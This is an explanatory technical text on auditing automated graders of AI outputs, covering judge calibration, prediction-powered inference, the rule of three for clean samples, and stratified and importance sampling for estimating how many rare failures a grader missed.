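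Choi and colleagues compared using human labels to calibrate a judge with using them to check answers directly, across 56 pairings of one model with another as its judge. Calibration needed fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether calibrating it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would take four times as many labels as a direct check. GPT-5.5 was mostly right, so a judge that accepts nearly everything can score well without telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison also favours the judges because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate them.

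A team may only want to show that the failure rate is below some tolerance. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the correction into a test for this. They calculate the share of outputs the judge would be expected to flag if the failure rate equaled the tolerance, then set a lower threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. A system passes only if the judge flags a smaller share than the lowered threshold. They prove that, with large samples, a sufficiently good judge makes this test more likely than direct review to pass a safe system, and that the judge must be better when the true failure rate is lower. They also caution that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny, and that a team should not choose its judge using the same labels it uses for the test.

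Prediction-powered inference adds the average error found in a reviewed sample to the judge's average verdict over all outputs. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* traces the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. It does not need recall or the false positive rate, and with sampling weights it gives the same answer as the direct audit. In the running example, it starts with 1,000 flags, subtracts the 200 false alarms, and adds 66.6 for the one missed failure in the sample, which gives about 867.

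Without separate sampling of the flagged outputs, the basic version can estimate rare failures poorly. If the base rate is 0.1% and the grader has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, most flags are false alarms. A random sample contains only a few of them, so the estimate of their number is uncertain, and the variance is about ten times that of reference review alone. Choi and colleagues note that later versions, such as PPI++, rely more on the grader when it is more useful, though estimating its usefulness from few labels adds uncertainty.

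*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses a closely related estimate to calculate how many human reviews a study needs. The estimate is "doubly robust", meaning it is valid if either the prediction of human ratings or the chance of each output being reviewed is right. Because an auditor sets the chances of review, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge. If the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings are enough, but the study needs at least 60 human ratings however many outputs the judge rates. When every output has the same chance of review, Kim's formula rearranges into Tenenbein's, and the share of variation explained, 70% here, is K.

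Taking this figure from a pilot study requires care when failures are rare, because K depends on the base rate. The grader with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a K of about 0.80 on a benchmark where half the outputs are failures, but about 0.07 on traffic where one output in a thousand is a failure. On the benchmark, one review with the grader is worth about five without it, but on the real traffic it is worth only 1.08.

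With few labels, estimates of a judge's recall can be implausible. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate, recall and false positive rate together, and restrict the last two to ranges calculated from the labelled data. Without those limits, the method is Tenenbein's maximum likelihood estimate. The limits add some bias but lower the variance. They reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that did not stratify the outputs.

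For rare failures, however, the limits on recall may reflect little evidence. Shen and colleagues first treat every value of recall as equally likely, then update on the labelled data and keep the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. If the labelled sample contains no failures, that range runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, however good the grader is. The method also assumes that the labelled outputs and those that only the judge has read come from the same population.

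### Error rates from another population

If a team reuses last month's expert labels to estimate this month's failures, the methods give different answers because each assumes that a different quantity has stayed the same. Suppose last month's figures match the running example with 800 missed failures, so recall was 50%, precision was 80% and the base rate was 0.16%. The table shows each method's estimate for this month under two possible changes.

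| Method | What it carries over | Failures become ten times as common (truth 1.6%) | Recall halves (truth 0.16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate | precision and elusion rate | 0.74% | 0.13% |
| Prediction-powered inference | average error in the grader's verdicts | 0.88% | 0.12% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | recall and false positive rate | 1.6% | 0.08% |

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction to handle the first change. They argue that a calibration set often has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test data, but that the same judge with the same instructions should treat each kind of answer the same way. In their simulations, with a true accuracy of 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration data, only this correction stayed unbiased.

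The second change breaks that assumption. If this month's failures are harder to recognise, recall falls and the grader flags fewer outputs, so the corrected failure rate falls as if the AI system had improved. Recall can change when the topics, users or AI agent change, even if the grader stays the same.

A grader flags fewer outputs both when there are fewer failures and when it misses more of them, so the flagged share alone is not enough to tell which has happened. A random sample of this month's unflagged outputs can distinguish the two if it contains enough failures. In the example, if recall has halved, there are now 1,200 missed failures, and a sample of 15,000 unflagged outputs should contain about 18 of them. If the base rate has halved and recall has not changed, the sample should contain about 6.

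## How many unflagged outputs to review when failures are rare

Suppose the grader in the running example missed 200 failures. A random sample of 300 unflagged outputs would have a 94% chance of containing none of them. If the grader missed 7,200 failures, or nine in every ten, the chance would still be 11%. When failures are rare, experts will often find none in a sample small enough for them to read. Finding none still limits how many failures the grader can plausibly have missed.

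### The bound from a clean sample

If a share e of the unflagged outputs are failures, an output drawn at random has a 1 − e chance of being harmless, and n such outputs have a (1 − e)^n chance of all being harmless. The larger e is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05, which gives e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

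*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small clinical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect.

After 300 clean reviews, the upper bound on the elusion rate is 0.99%, which allows for about 9,900 missed failures among the 999,000 unflagged outputs. The grader caught only 800 failures, so its miss rate could be as high as 92.5%.

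The 95% bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e when e is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. For 97.5% confidence the 3 becomes 3.7, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

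The rule also shows how easily a small test can miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. This model would produce no failures on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts. It would take 29,956 prompts for a model that fails once in 10,000 and 299,572 for one that fails once in 100,000.

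The figure of 9,900 missed failures is an upper bound, and the 300 clean reviews are also compatible with none. An auditor who reported 9,900 as the likely number would be making a mistake that also arises with drug side effects. Drug regulators tell companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect that never appeared in the trials look more common than it is.

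### From a tolerated miss rate to a sample size

Suppose a company wants to show that its grader misses at most 20% of failures. If the base rate is 0.1%, then missing 20% of failures means missing 0.02% of all outputs. Nearly all outputs are unflagged, so the elusion rate would also be about 0.02%, and the auditor needs a sample large enough for 3/n to be that small. In general,

n = 3 / (base rate × tolerated miss rate).

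The base rate includes the missed failures, so the auditor doesn't know it in advance. The number of caught failures is a better starting point. If the grader caught C failures and the tolerated miss rate is d, it may have missed up to C × d/(1 − d). With U unflagged outputs, the formula becomes

n = 3 × U × (1 − d) / (C × d).

If the grader caught 800 failures and the tolerated miss rate is 20%, up to 200 missed failures are acceptable, and n is about 15,000. The table gives n, the number of unflagged outputs to review without finding a failure, for this and other cases.

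| Caught failures per million outputs | Miss rate at most 50% | At most 20% | At most 10% | At most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (running example) | 3,700 | 15,000 | 34,000 | 71,000 |
| 80 | 37,000 | 150,000 | 340,000 | 710,000 |
| 8 | 370,000 | 1.5 million | 3.4 million | 7.1 million |

These figures are for a simple random sample from a very large log. Sampling more heavily where the grader's scores were high can reduce them. If the grader caught no failures, finding none in a sample can't rule out a 100% miss rate, because a single missed failure would make the rate 100%.

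Lawyers have often used fixed sample sizes instead. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) explains that a "margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level" just means a random sample of 385 documents, and that ±2% means one of about 2,400. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 in legal discovery. These margins are in percentage points of the elusion rate, and in the running example an elusion rate of only 0.08% means the grader missed half the failures. If reviewers found no failures in a sample of 385, the miss rate could still be as high as 91%. With a sample of 2,399, it could be as high as 61%.

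The same sample result can be reassuring or worrying, depending on how many relevant documents the search found. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* describes a search that leaves 100,000 documents unread. Reviewers sample 383 of them and find 5 relevant ones, which implies that the search missed between 400 and 3,000. Its recall would be between 91% and 99% if it had found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if it had found only 4,000.

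Slingshot AI's audit of its mental health chatbot, Ash, shows the same gap between a low elusion rate and a low miss rate. For *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. In none of them did a user at risk of suicide or self-harm go without crisis resources, so by the rule of three this happens in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only 6 of the 600 conversations (1%) involved such a risk, so a rate of 0.5% could still mean that users went without crisis resources in half of the conversations where they were at risk. A language model judge had flagged all six, but with so few cases the 95% interval for its recall ran from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of this size could fail to pick up rare but serious kinds of miss.

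### What one or two failures do to the bound

When the experts find failures, the exact method applied earlier to one failure in 15,000 reviews works for any count. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of failures in n independent draws. As a rule of thumb, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. The table shows the upper bounds on missed failures and the corresponding miss rates in the running example.

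| Failures found | 300 reviewed | 3,000 reviewed | 15,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 (93%) | 1,000 (55%) | 200 (20%) |
| 1 | 15,700 (95%) | 1,600 (66%) | 316 (28%) |
| 2 | 20,800 (96%) | 2,100 (72%) | 419 (34%) |

To support a 20% bound after one failure, the sample would need about 23,700 outputs instead of 15,000. After two failures, it would need about 31,400.

The binomial calculation assumes that the experts could draw the same output twice. In practice they take each output out of the pile once they have read it, so the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution. If M of the U unflagged outputs are failures, the chance that a sample of n contains exactly k of them is

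C(M, k) × C(U − M, n − k) / C(U, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The upper bound on M follows in the same way. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) uses this method to check ballots when a sample contains few errors. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, provide a package for the R programming language, hyperMCI, for auditors who want an interval with both a lower and an upper end.

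With 15,000 reviews in the running example, the exact bounds are 198, 314 and 417 missed failures, close to those in the table. The correction matters when the experts review a large share of the unflagged outputs. Suppose the grader had caught only 8 failures in the month's million outputs. Showing a miss rate of at most 50% would take about 283,000 clean reviews, compared with 370,000 under the planning formula. Showing a miss rate of at most 20% would take about 632,000, while the formula gives 1.5 million, which is more than the month's total.

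The size of the log usually makes little difference to the bound on the elusion rate. e-Discovery Team's *Introducing "ei-Recall"* argues that a sample of 1,500 documents is more reliable when drawn from a collection of 150,000 than from one of 1.5 million, but the difference is tiny. If the sample contains no relevant documents, the upper bound on the elusion rate is 0.198% for the smaller collection and 0.200% for the larger. The number of documents that could be missing does grow with the collection, from about 300 to about 3,000.

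*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) used the exact method in a study of a type of bug in the software that runs AI models. A language model screened 7,509 public bug reports and security records, people reviewed the ones it didn't exclude, and the study kept 264. When people checked a sample of the few thousand records the model had excluded, they found 4 that belonged in the study. This implies that the model missed about 45, with an interval from 14 to 111. Recall was therefore somewhere between 70% and 95%, a wide range because the sample contained so few misses.

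### A good grader often fails the test

If a team accepts a grader only when a sample of 15,000 unflagged outputs contains no failures, a grader that misses 20% of failures or more will pass at most 5% of the time. But a much better grader may not pass either. In the running example, a grader that misses 5% of failures has let through about 42. A sample of 15,000 should contain 0.63 of them on average, so it will contain none only 53% of the time.

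Reviewing a larger sample and allowing a few failures makes good graders more likely to pass the test. Each row of the next table shows a test that a grader with a 20% miss rate would pass 5% of the time, and how often three better graders would pass it.

| Reviews | Failures allowed | Passes if true miss rate is 1% | If 5% | If 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0 | 89% | 53% | 26% |
| 23,700 | 1 | 98% | 74% | 38% |
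| 31,400 | 2 | over 99% | 85% | 47% |
| 38,700 | 3 | over 99% | 92% | 55% |

The team has to choose a row before the review starts. Suppose it plans for 15,000 reviews with no failures, finds one, and continues to 23,700, hoping to find no more. A grader with a 20% miss rate would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it could pass at either sample size.

The same problem affects the sample size that ACEDS recommends for its second search, which found 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. To show a recall of at least 75%, ACEDS calculates that reviewers should read 1,078 of the unread documents and find no more than 7 relevant ones. The calculation assumes a true elusion rate of about 0.65%, half the highest rate consistent with 75% recall. But at that rate the sample would contain 7 relevant documents on average, and more than 7 about two times in five. A team that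 wants a better chance of passing needs a larger sample than the minimum.

### Reviewing until enough failures turn up

An auditor can also estimate recall by sampling from all outputs, flagged and unflagged. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) compares this direct method with an "accept-on-zero" test, which passes only if a sample contains no failures. Its examples come from legal discovery.

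In the direct method, reviewers read randomly chosen documents until they have found about 400 relevant ones, then estimate recall, to within about five percentage points, as the share of those that the search had retrieved. If a fraction p of the documents is relevant, finding 400 takes about 400/p reviews. The accept-on-zero test samples only the documents that the search left out, and the search passes if the sample contains no relevant ones. Dimm sets the chance of passing a search with less than 70% recall at 2.5%, which requires 3.7/(p × 0.3) reviews, or about 12/p.

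If recall in the running example were exactly 70%, the grader would have missed about 343 failures and the base rate would be 0.11%. The direct method would take about 350,000 reviews, more than a third of the month's outputs, while accept-on-zero would take about 11,000.

Accept-on-zero needs few reviews because it relies on very little evidence. A random 12/p documents from the whole collection would contain about 12 relevant ones, and the test in effect requires the search to have found all of them. Dimm calculates that a search is more likely to fail than pass unless its recall is above 94%. He compares this with a direct test that requires the search to have found at least 300 of 400 sampled relevant documents. Like accept-on-zero, the direct test passes a search with 70% recall less than 2.5% of the time, but it passes one with 80% recall more than 97.5% of the time. Requiring 80 out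 of 100 takes a quarter of the reviews but passes a search with 80% recall only about half the time.

Dimm also objects that a single borderline document can decide an accept-on-zero test, because the search passes if the reviewer judges the document not relevant and fails otherwise. In the direct method, one such decision changes the recall estimate by a quarter of a percentage point. Dimm proposes a test in several stages, which typically takes 100/p to 200/p reviews. When the base rate of failures in AI outputs is near 0.1%, even that test takes at least 100,000 reviews, so a small sample of unflagged outputs may be the only practical option. An auditor who uses a small sample should tell whoever commissioned the audit how likely a good grader is to fail the test.

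### How tight a bound needs to be

Exposing a very bad grader takes few reviews. If the grader in the running example missed 90% of failures, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain about 7 missed failures. Finding 7 gives a 95% lower bound of about 3,300 missed failures, or a miss rate of at least 80%, so the team can stop there and fix the grader. Approving a grader takes more than 1,000 reviews, because finding no failures in that sample would still leave open a miss rate of up to 79%.

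A small sample is also enough for someone who only needs to know that a problem is not widespread. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for faults such as broken tools and leaked answers in tests of AI agents. They assumed that human reviewers notice 80% of faults and an AI scanner 50%. To rule out faults in more than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts, they calculated that they would need about 75 transcripts in which humans found no fault, or about 120 in which the scanner found none. These figures match the rule of three with an allowance for missed faults, which for human reviewers gives 3/(0.05 × 0.8) = 75. The same allowance would raise the 15,000 reviews in the running example to 18,750. A sample of 75 could easily miss a fault that occurs in 1% of transcripts, but such a fault would change a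 benchmark score by at most one percentage point.

Lawyers need a bound on recall, though not always a tight one. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* recommends reading 2,230 of the documents that a review left out when at least 10% of the collection is relevant, rising to 12,050 when less than 1% is. The guidelines also accept a wider margin of error on recall when relevant documents are rarer. In the 10% case the margin is always within five percentage points, while below 1% it is within ten points for only half of the possible outcomes. According to the guidelines, a wide margin is acceptable if it excludes every level of recall that would plainly show an ineffective review. In the running example, reviewing 12,050 unflagged outputs and finding no failures would bound the miss rate at 24%. That may be enough for a company that wants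 to publish an approximate failure count, which it could report as between 800 and about 1,050.

Comparing two graders, or the same grader in two months, takes many more reviews. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which researchers run a model 2,000 times and typically see no failures, both before and after training meant to make failures rarer. Because "zero is not a rate", as the paper puts it, the tests can't show whether the training worked. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 trials on each side. The number of trials needed to detect a halving is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so detecting a fall from 800 missed failures to 400 in the running example would take about 46,000 reviews from each month.

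Kaur also bases the sample size on how harmful each wrong decision would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that before the test the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. A clean result, meaning no failures, then justifies release only if it is at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 0.1% and "safe" means half that, this requires 9,204 clean trials. In the running example, with 800 missed failures as the unacceptable case and 400 as the acceptable one, it requires about 11,500 clean reviews, roughly three times the 3,700 needed to bring the 95% bound on the miss rate down to 50%.

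For the rarest and most serious failures, an auditor may need to show that the grader missed no more than a handful of cases, whatever the miss rate. Anthropic's broad search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, and its first scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. Suppose an auditor wanted to rule out another four incidents among those. A random sample that covers a share f of the transcripts misses all four with probability (1 − f)^4, which is 5% when f is about 53%. The auditor would have to read about 249 million transcripts and find no incidents, which would take more than 4 million hours at one minute each. Ruling out even a single missed incident would mean reading 95% of the unflagged transcripts.

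Even if reviewers found no failures in a sample of 100,000 outputs, there could still be as many as about 14,000 incidents. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the most that a test could feasibly include. For failures too rare to rule out at that scale, she recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

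## Sampling more heavily where the grader was unsure

In the running example, an auditor needed 15,000 clean reviews to show that the grader misses at most 20% of failures. One reason is that the grader scored almost all the outputs in a plain random sample as very unlikely to be failures. An auditor who has the scores can divide the unflagged outputs into strata by score and review a larger share of those just under the flagging threshold.

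### An example with three score bands

Suppose the grader caught 800 failures and missed 156, a miss rate of 16%. The auditor splits the 999,000 unflagged outputs into three score bands and can review 6,000 of them. The table shows how many missed failures are in each band, which the auditor doesn't know, and how the most precise design divides the reviews among the bands.

| Score band | Outputs | Missed failures | Reviews | Sampling weight | Missed failures expected in the sample |
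|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 9,000 | 120 | 1,240 | 7.3 | 16.5 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 30 | 1,970 | 45.7 | 0.7 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 6 | 2,790 | 323 | 0.02 |

A uniform sample, in which every output has the same chance of selection, would contain about one missed failure on average and none 39% of the time. Each one found would count as 166.5 failures, so the estimate could only be a multiple of that, such as 0, 167 or 333. The estimate's standard error is about 161, more than the true total of 156.

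The design in the table has a standard error of about 65. If the experts find 17 failures near the threshold, one in the middle band and none in the lowest, the estimate is about 169 missed failures (17 × 7.26 + 1 × 45.7).

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) expresses such gains as an effective sample size, the number of uniformly sampled reviews that would give the same accuracy. Here that is 6,000 × (161/65)², or about 37,000.

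Survey software often reports a different figure under the same name, using the statistician Leslie Kish's formula, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For this design it is only about 3,400. Kish's figure describes how well the sample would measure something unrelated to the scores, such as the share of outputs written in Spanish, so an auditor who reuses the sample for a question like that loses precision.

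### How to divide the reviews

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, compared random sampling within strata with hand-picking typical cases. The division of reviews that gives the smallest standard error now bears his name. Under Neyman allocation, the number of reviews for stratum h is

n_h = n × N_h S_h / (sum of N × S over all strata),

where n is the total number of reviews, N_h is the number of outputs in the stratum, and S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), with p_h the share of them that are failures. When failures are rare, N_h S_h is close to √(N_h × M_h), where M_h is the number of missed failures in the stratum. For the three bands this gives about 1,039, 1,643 and 2,324. The lowest band therefore gets 46% of the reviews even though it holds 4% of the missed failures. Outputs near the threshold are 2,000 times as likely to be failures as those in the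 lowest band, and the auditor reviews them at about 44 times the rate.

Dividing the reviews in proportion to the expected misses would put 4,615, 1,154 and 231 reviews in the three bands. The standard error would be about 161, no better than with a uniform sample, because any failure found in the lowest band would count as about 3,900 failures in the estimate. Dividing the reviews in proportion to the size of each band doesn't help either, with a standard error of 160.

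How many reviews Neyman allocation can save depends on how strongly the missed failures are concentrated in particular strata. If each stratum holds a share a of the outputs and a share b of the missed failures, Neyman allocation needs (Σ√(a × b))² times as many reviews as uniform sampling for the same standard error, where the sum is over all strata. In the example this is 0.16, or about one-sixth as many reviews.

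Advice based on common outcomes may not apply to rare failures. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend starting by dividing outputs into score bands and reviewing a sample from each in proportion to its size. In one of their tests, using ten bands cut the mean squared error by about two thirds. But they were estimating quantities such as how often people preferred one answer to another, and the averages differed widely between bands. In the three-band example, nearly every output in every band is harmless, so the same method gains almost nothing.

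Unequal allocation can also save little. In Kim's example, a model judge's ratings explain 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other. Sampling the two strata at different rates saves at most 12.9% of the human reviews.

Separating flagged from unflagged outputs is not enough to find many missed failures, because the unflagged group is so large. Mohl and colleagues, who looked for faults in tests of AI agents, aimed to review 25 transcripts from each test that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not. They struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed faults, and their estimates of the scanner's recall had wide intervals.

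Neyman's formula also needs the number of missed failures in each stratum, which is what the audit is meant to estimate. Biostatisticians often handle this by reviewing in waves. In *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification*, Lotspeich, Shaw and colleagues (2022) check some medical records first, use the results to estimate the unknown quantities, and then choose which records to check next. They also set a minimum number of records for every stratum.

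A first wave helps less when failures are very rare. If experts reviewed 200 outputs from each of the three bands, they would find, on average, 2.7 failures near the threshold, 0.07 in the middle band and 0.001 in the lowest. They would almost certainly see no difference between the lower two bands. An auditor who applied the formula literally would also assign no further reviews to any band with no failures in the first wave.

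Reusing the first wave's results can also make the final interval too narrow. When Liu and colleagues let a first wave set the quotas and then pooled all the labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The auditor can avoid this by basing the quotas on an earlier month's audit.

Review time can also differ between strata. If a long agent run takes four times as long to review as a single response, the auditor should halve the sampling rate for such runs. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) gives a general method for choosing the selection probabilities that minimise the variance at a fixed cost.

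### Giving each output its own chance

The auditor can use importance sampling instead of bands, giving each output its own chance of selection based on its score. Pinterest uses machine scores in a similar way to sample posts, and financial auditors often sample invoices in proportion to their value.

There are two standard ways to turn such a sample into an estimate. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is for samples in which no output can appear twice. It adds up the weights of the failures that the experts found:

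estimated missed failures = sum of 1/π_i over the failures found,

where π_i is the chance that output i is in the sample. The calculation that gave 169 was an example of this.

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is for samples drawn one output at a time, with every output back in the pool before each draw:

estimated missed failures = (1/n) × sum of 1/q_i over the draws that produced a failure,

where q_i is the chance of drawing output i on a single draw and n is the number of draws. An output drawn twice counts twice. When the sample is a small part of the pool, π_i is close to n × q_i and the two estimators nearly agree. They differ where the auditor samples heavily. Drawing 1,240 times from the 9,000 outputs near the threshold would waste about 80 draws on repeats, so an auditor who can prevent repeats should do so.

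Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that their average over all possible samples equals the true total. *Sampling from Finite Populations*, by Montaquila and Kalton, requires every unit to have a chance of selection above zero. This rule matters even when the grader's scores look reliable. If the auditor in the example skipped the lowest band and used all 6,000 reviews on the other two, the standard error would fall from 65 to about 35, and the estimate would be only 6 too low on average. But, as with unlogged traffic, the estimate would be the same even if the lowest band held 6,000 missed failures.

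Low-scoring bands usually contain some positives. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) describes a model that estimated the probability that two records matched. The lowest of its ten score bands contained 55,466 pairs, of which about 94 (0.17%) were true matches.

### One failure with a huge weight

An unbiased estimate can still be absurd. In *Inverse Probability Weighting*, Datta and Polson (2026) retell the statistician Basu's fable about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants. He plans to weigh Sambo, a typical one, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random choice, and gives Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each of the other 49 elephants a chance of 1 in 4,900. Sambo is chosen, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of his weight. If the statistician had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant,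 the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

The statistician's estimate is exactly right on average over all possible draws, but individual estimates are useless because the chances of selection are unrelated to the elephants' weights. An audit has the same problem when an output's chance of selection is far too small relative to its actual chance of being a failure. In the three-band example, finding one failure in the lowest band would raise the estimate from 169 to about 492, and this should happen in about 2% of audits. If the lowest band had received only 231 reviews, one failure there would add about 3,900 to the estimate.

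Reviewers could also create such a hit by mistakenly marking a harmless output as a failure. In the lowest band, a single mistake would add more than twice the true total to the estimate. The auditor should set a maximum weight in advance and raise the sampling rate wherever the weight would exceed it.

Datta and Polson also describe the Hájek estimator, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the sampling weights and then multiplies by the known population size. For the elephants, it gives a sensible estimate, 50 times the weight of whichever elephant the statistician draws. In a stratified audit, it gives the same answer as Horvitz–Thompson, because the sampling weights in each band already add up to the band's size.

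### What the lowest band can still hide

Score bands improve the estimate much more than the 95% upper bound. The lowest band in the example gets about 2,800 reviews. If all of them are clean, the upper bound for that band is still nearly 970 missed failures, more than six times the true total for all three bands. Lowering it to 100 would take about 27,000 clean reviews, more than four times the whole budget.

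The usual standard error formula hides this problem because it estimates the uncertainty in each band from the failures found there, so a band with none contributes zero. For the sample with 17, 1 and 0 failures, the formula gives a standard error of about 55 and an upper bound of about 260 missed failures in total. The auditor needs to calculate an exact bound for any band with few or no failures.

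If the sample contains no failures, the upper bound on the number the grader missed is roughly three times the largest sampling weight, because failures are least likely to be sampled where the weight is largest. A uniform sample of 6,000 gives every output a weight of 166.5, so its bound is about 500. Under Neyman allocation, the largest weight is 323 and the bound is nearly 970. Equal weights make the largest weight as small as possible, so for a given number of reviews, a uniform sample gives the tightest bound that doesn't rely on the scores.

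A mixed design can give much of the benefit of both uniform and Neyman allocation. Suppose the auditor allocates 3,000 reviews uniformly and the other 3,000 by Neyman's formula. The lowest band then gets about 4,100 reviews. Compared with pure Neyman allocation, the standard error rises from 65 to about 72, but the upper bound for that band falls from nearly 970 to about 660. The mixed design is usually better for an auditor who has to report an upper bound.

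Li and colleagues also propose mixing, but because scores can be poor. Their method repairs one that Zrnic and Candès introduced in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), which gives priority to cases where a model is least certain. Li and colleagues tested both on a survey of voters, using a model trained on little data to predict who approved of a presidential candidate. Choosing the voters the model was least certain about gave a smaller effective sample size than choosing at random, and a mixture of the two gave a larger one than either. They set the proportions of the mixture by estimating how large the model's errors are for different cases, and they allow for those estimates being wrong too.

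### When the grader is confidently wrong

Poor scores don't bias a stratified estimate, as Choi and colleagues showed for confidence bands, but they can make it very imprecise. Suppose the lowest band in the example holds 300 missed failures instead of 6, because the grader doesn't recognise some kind of failure and scores it near zero. The true total is then 450. An auditor who trusted the scores when allocating the same 6,000 reviews would have a standard error of about 315, compared with 274 for a uniform sample. In 39% of these audits, the sample from the lowest band would contain no failures, and the estimates from those audits would average about 150, a third of the true total.

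Liu and colleagues used 250 human labels to estimate how often each of 19 question-answering systems gave answers that its cited evidence supported. They grouped the answers into bands by an automatic score, which also guided how many labels each band received. For one system, the scores in the top band were almost 1, which implied that nearly every answer in it was supported, but people judged only 77% of them to be supported. The score-based allocation cut that band from 25 labels to 5, and the mean squared error of the estimate rose by 71.7%. For another system, the allocation moved labels away from bands where people's verdicts never varied, and the error fell by 49.5%.

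They also tested more and less extreme scores. Sharpening the probabilities, so that 0.8 became 0.94, raised the error in 26 of 27 cases. Softening them, so that 0.8 became 0.67, lowered it in 20. An auditor who doesn't know how reliable the scores are should therefore treat them as overconfident and sample more evenly.

The auditor can also build strata from signals that don't depend on the grader, such as user complaints, the verdict of a model from another developer, the language of the conversation, or how closely a request resembles past confirmed failures. Suppose a second model objects to 20,000 of the 900,000 outputs in the lowest band, and 200 of the band's 300 missed failures are among them. If the auditor moves 500 of the band's reviews to this new stratum, the experts should find about five failures there, with less than a 1% chance of finding none, and the standard error falls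 from 315 to about 220. But if they find no failures in the rest of the band, the upper bound on missed failures there rises to about 1,150.

A signal has to predict failures well to save many reviews. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two models 5,694 risky prompts five times each, then ran the prompts another 150 times. A program learned from the first-round results and the wording of the prompts to rank those that had not yet produced a harmful answer. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for one model and 18.7% for the other.

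At least three quarters of those failures were therefore outside the top group. If missed failures were rare and followed the 25.4% pattern, Neyman allocation would save only about 4% of reviews. The signal was also not fully independent, because the program learned from the verdicts of an automated judge, which caught 76% of the failures that a human found. Signals like this are more useful for checking whether the grader has a blind spot than for shrinking the audit.

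### Stratified importance sampling

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often a deployed classifier is wrong. It combines stratified sampling with a separate selection probability for each item, and is meant for teams that must order all their labels in one batch.

1. Divide the outputs into strata using features such as the predicted class, a customer's age or the version of the model.
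2. Give each stratum a number of reviews in proportion to its size.
3. Within each stratum, draw outputs with chances proportional to score^α, where the score reflects how uncertain the classifier was and α sets how strongly to favour uncertain cases.

Each stratum's estimated error rate is the average of z × p/q over its draws, where z is 1 if the output is an error and 0 otherwise, p is the output's chance of being drawn under uniform sampling from the stratum, and q is its actual chance of being drawn. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator expressed as a rate. The overall estimate is the average of the strata's estimates, weighted by stratum size.

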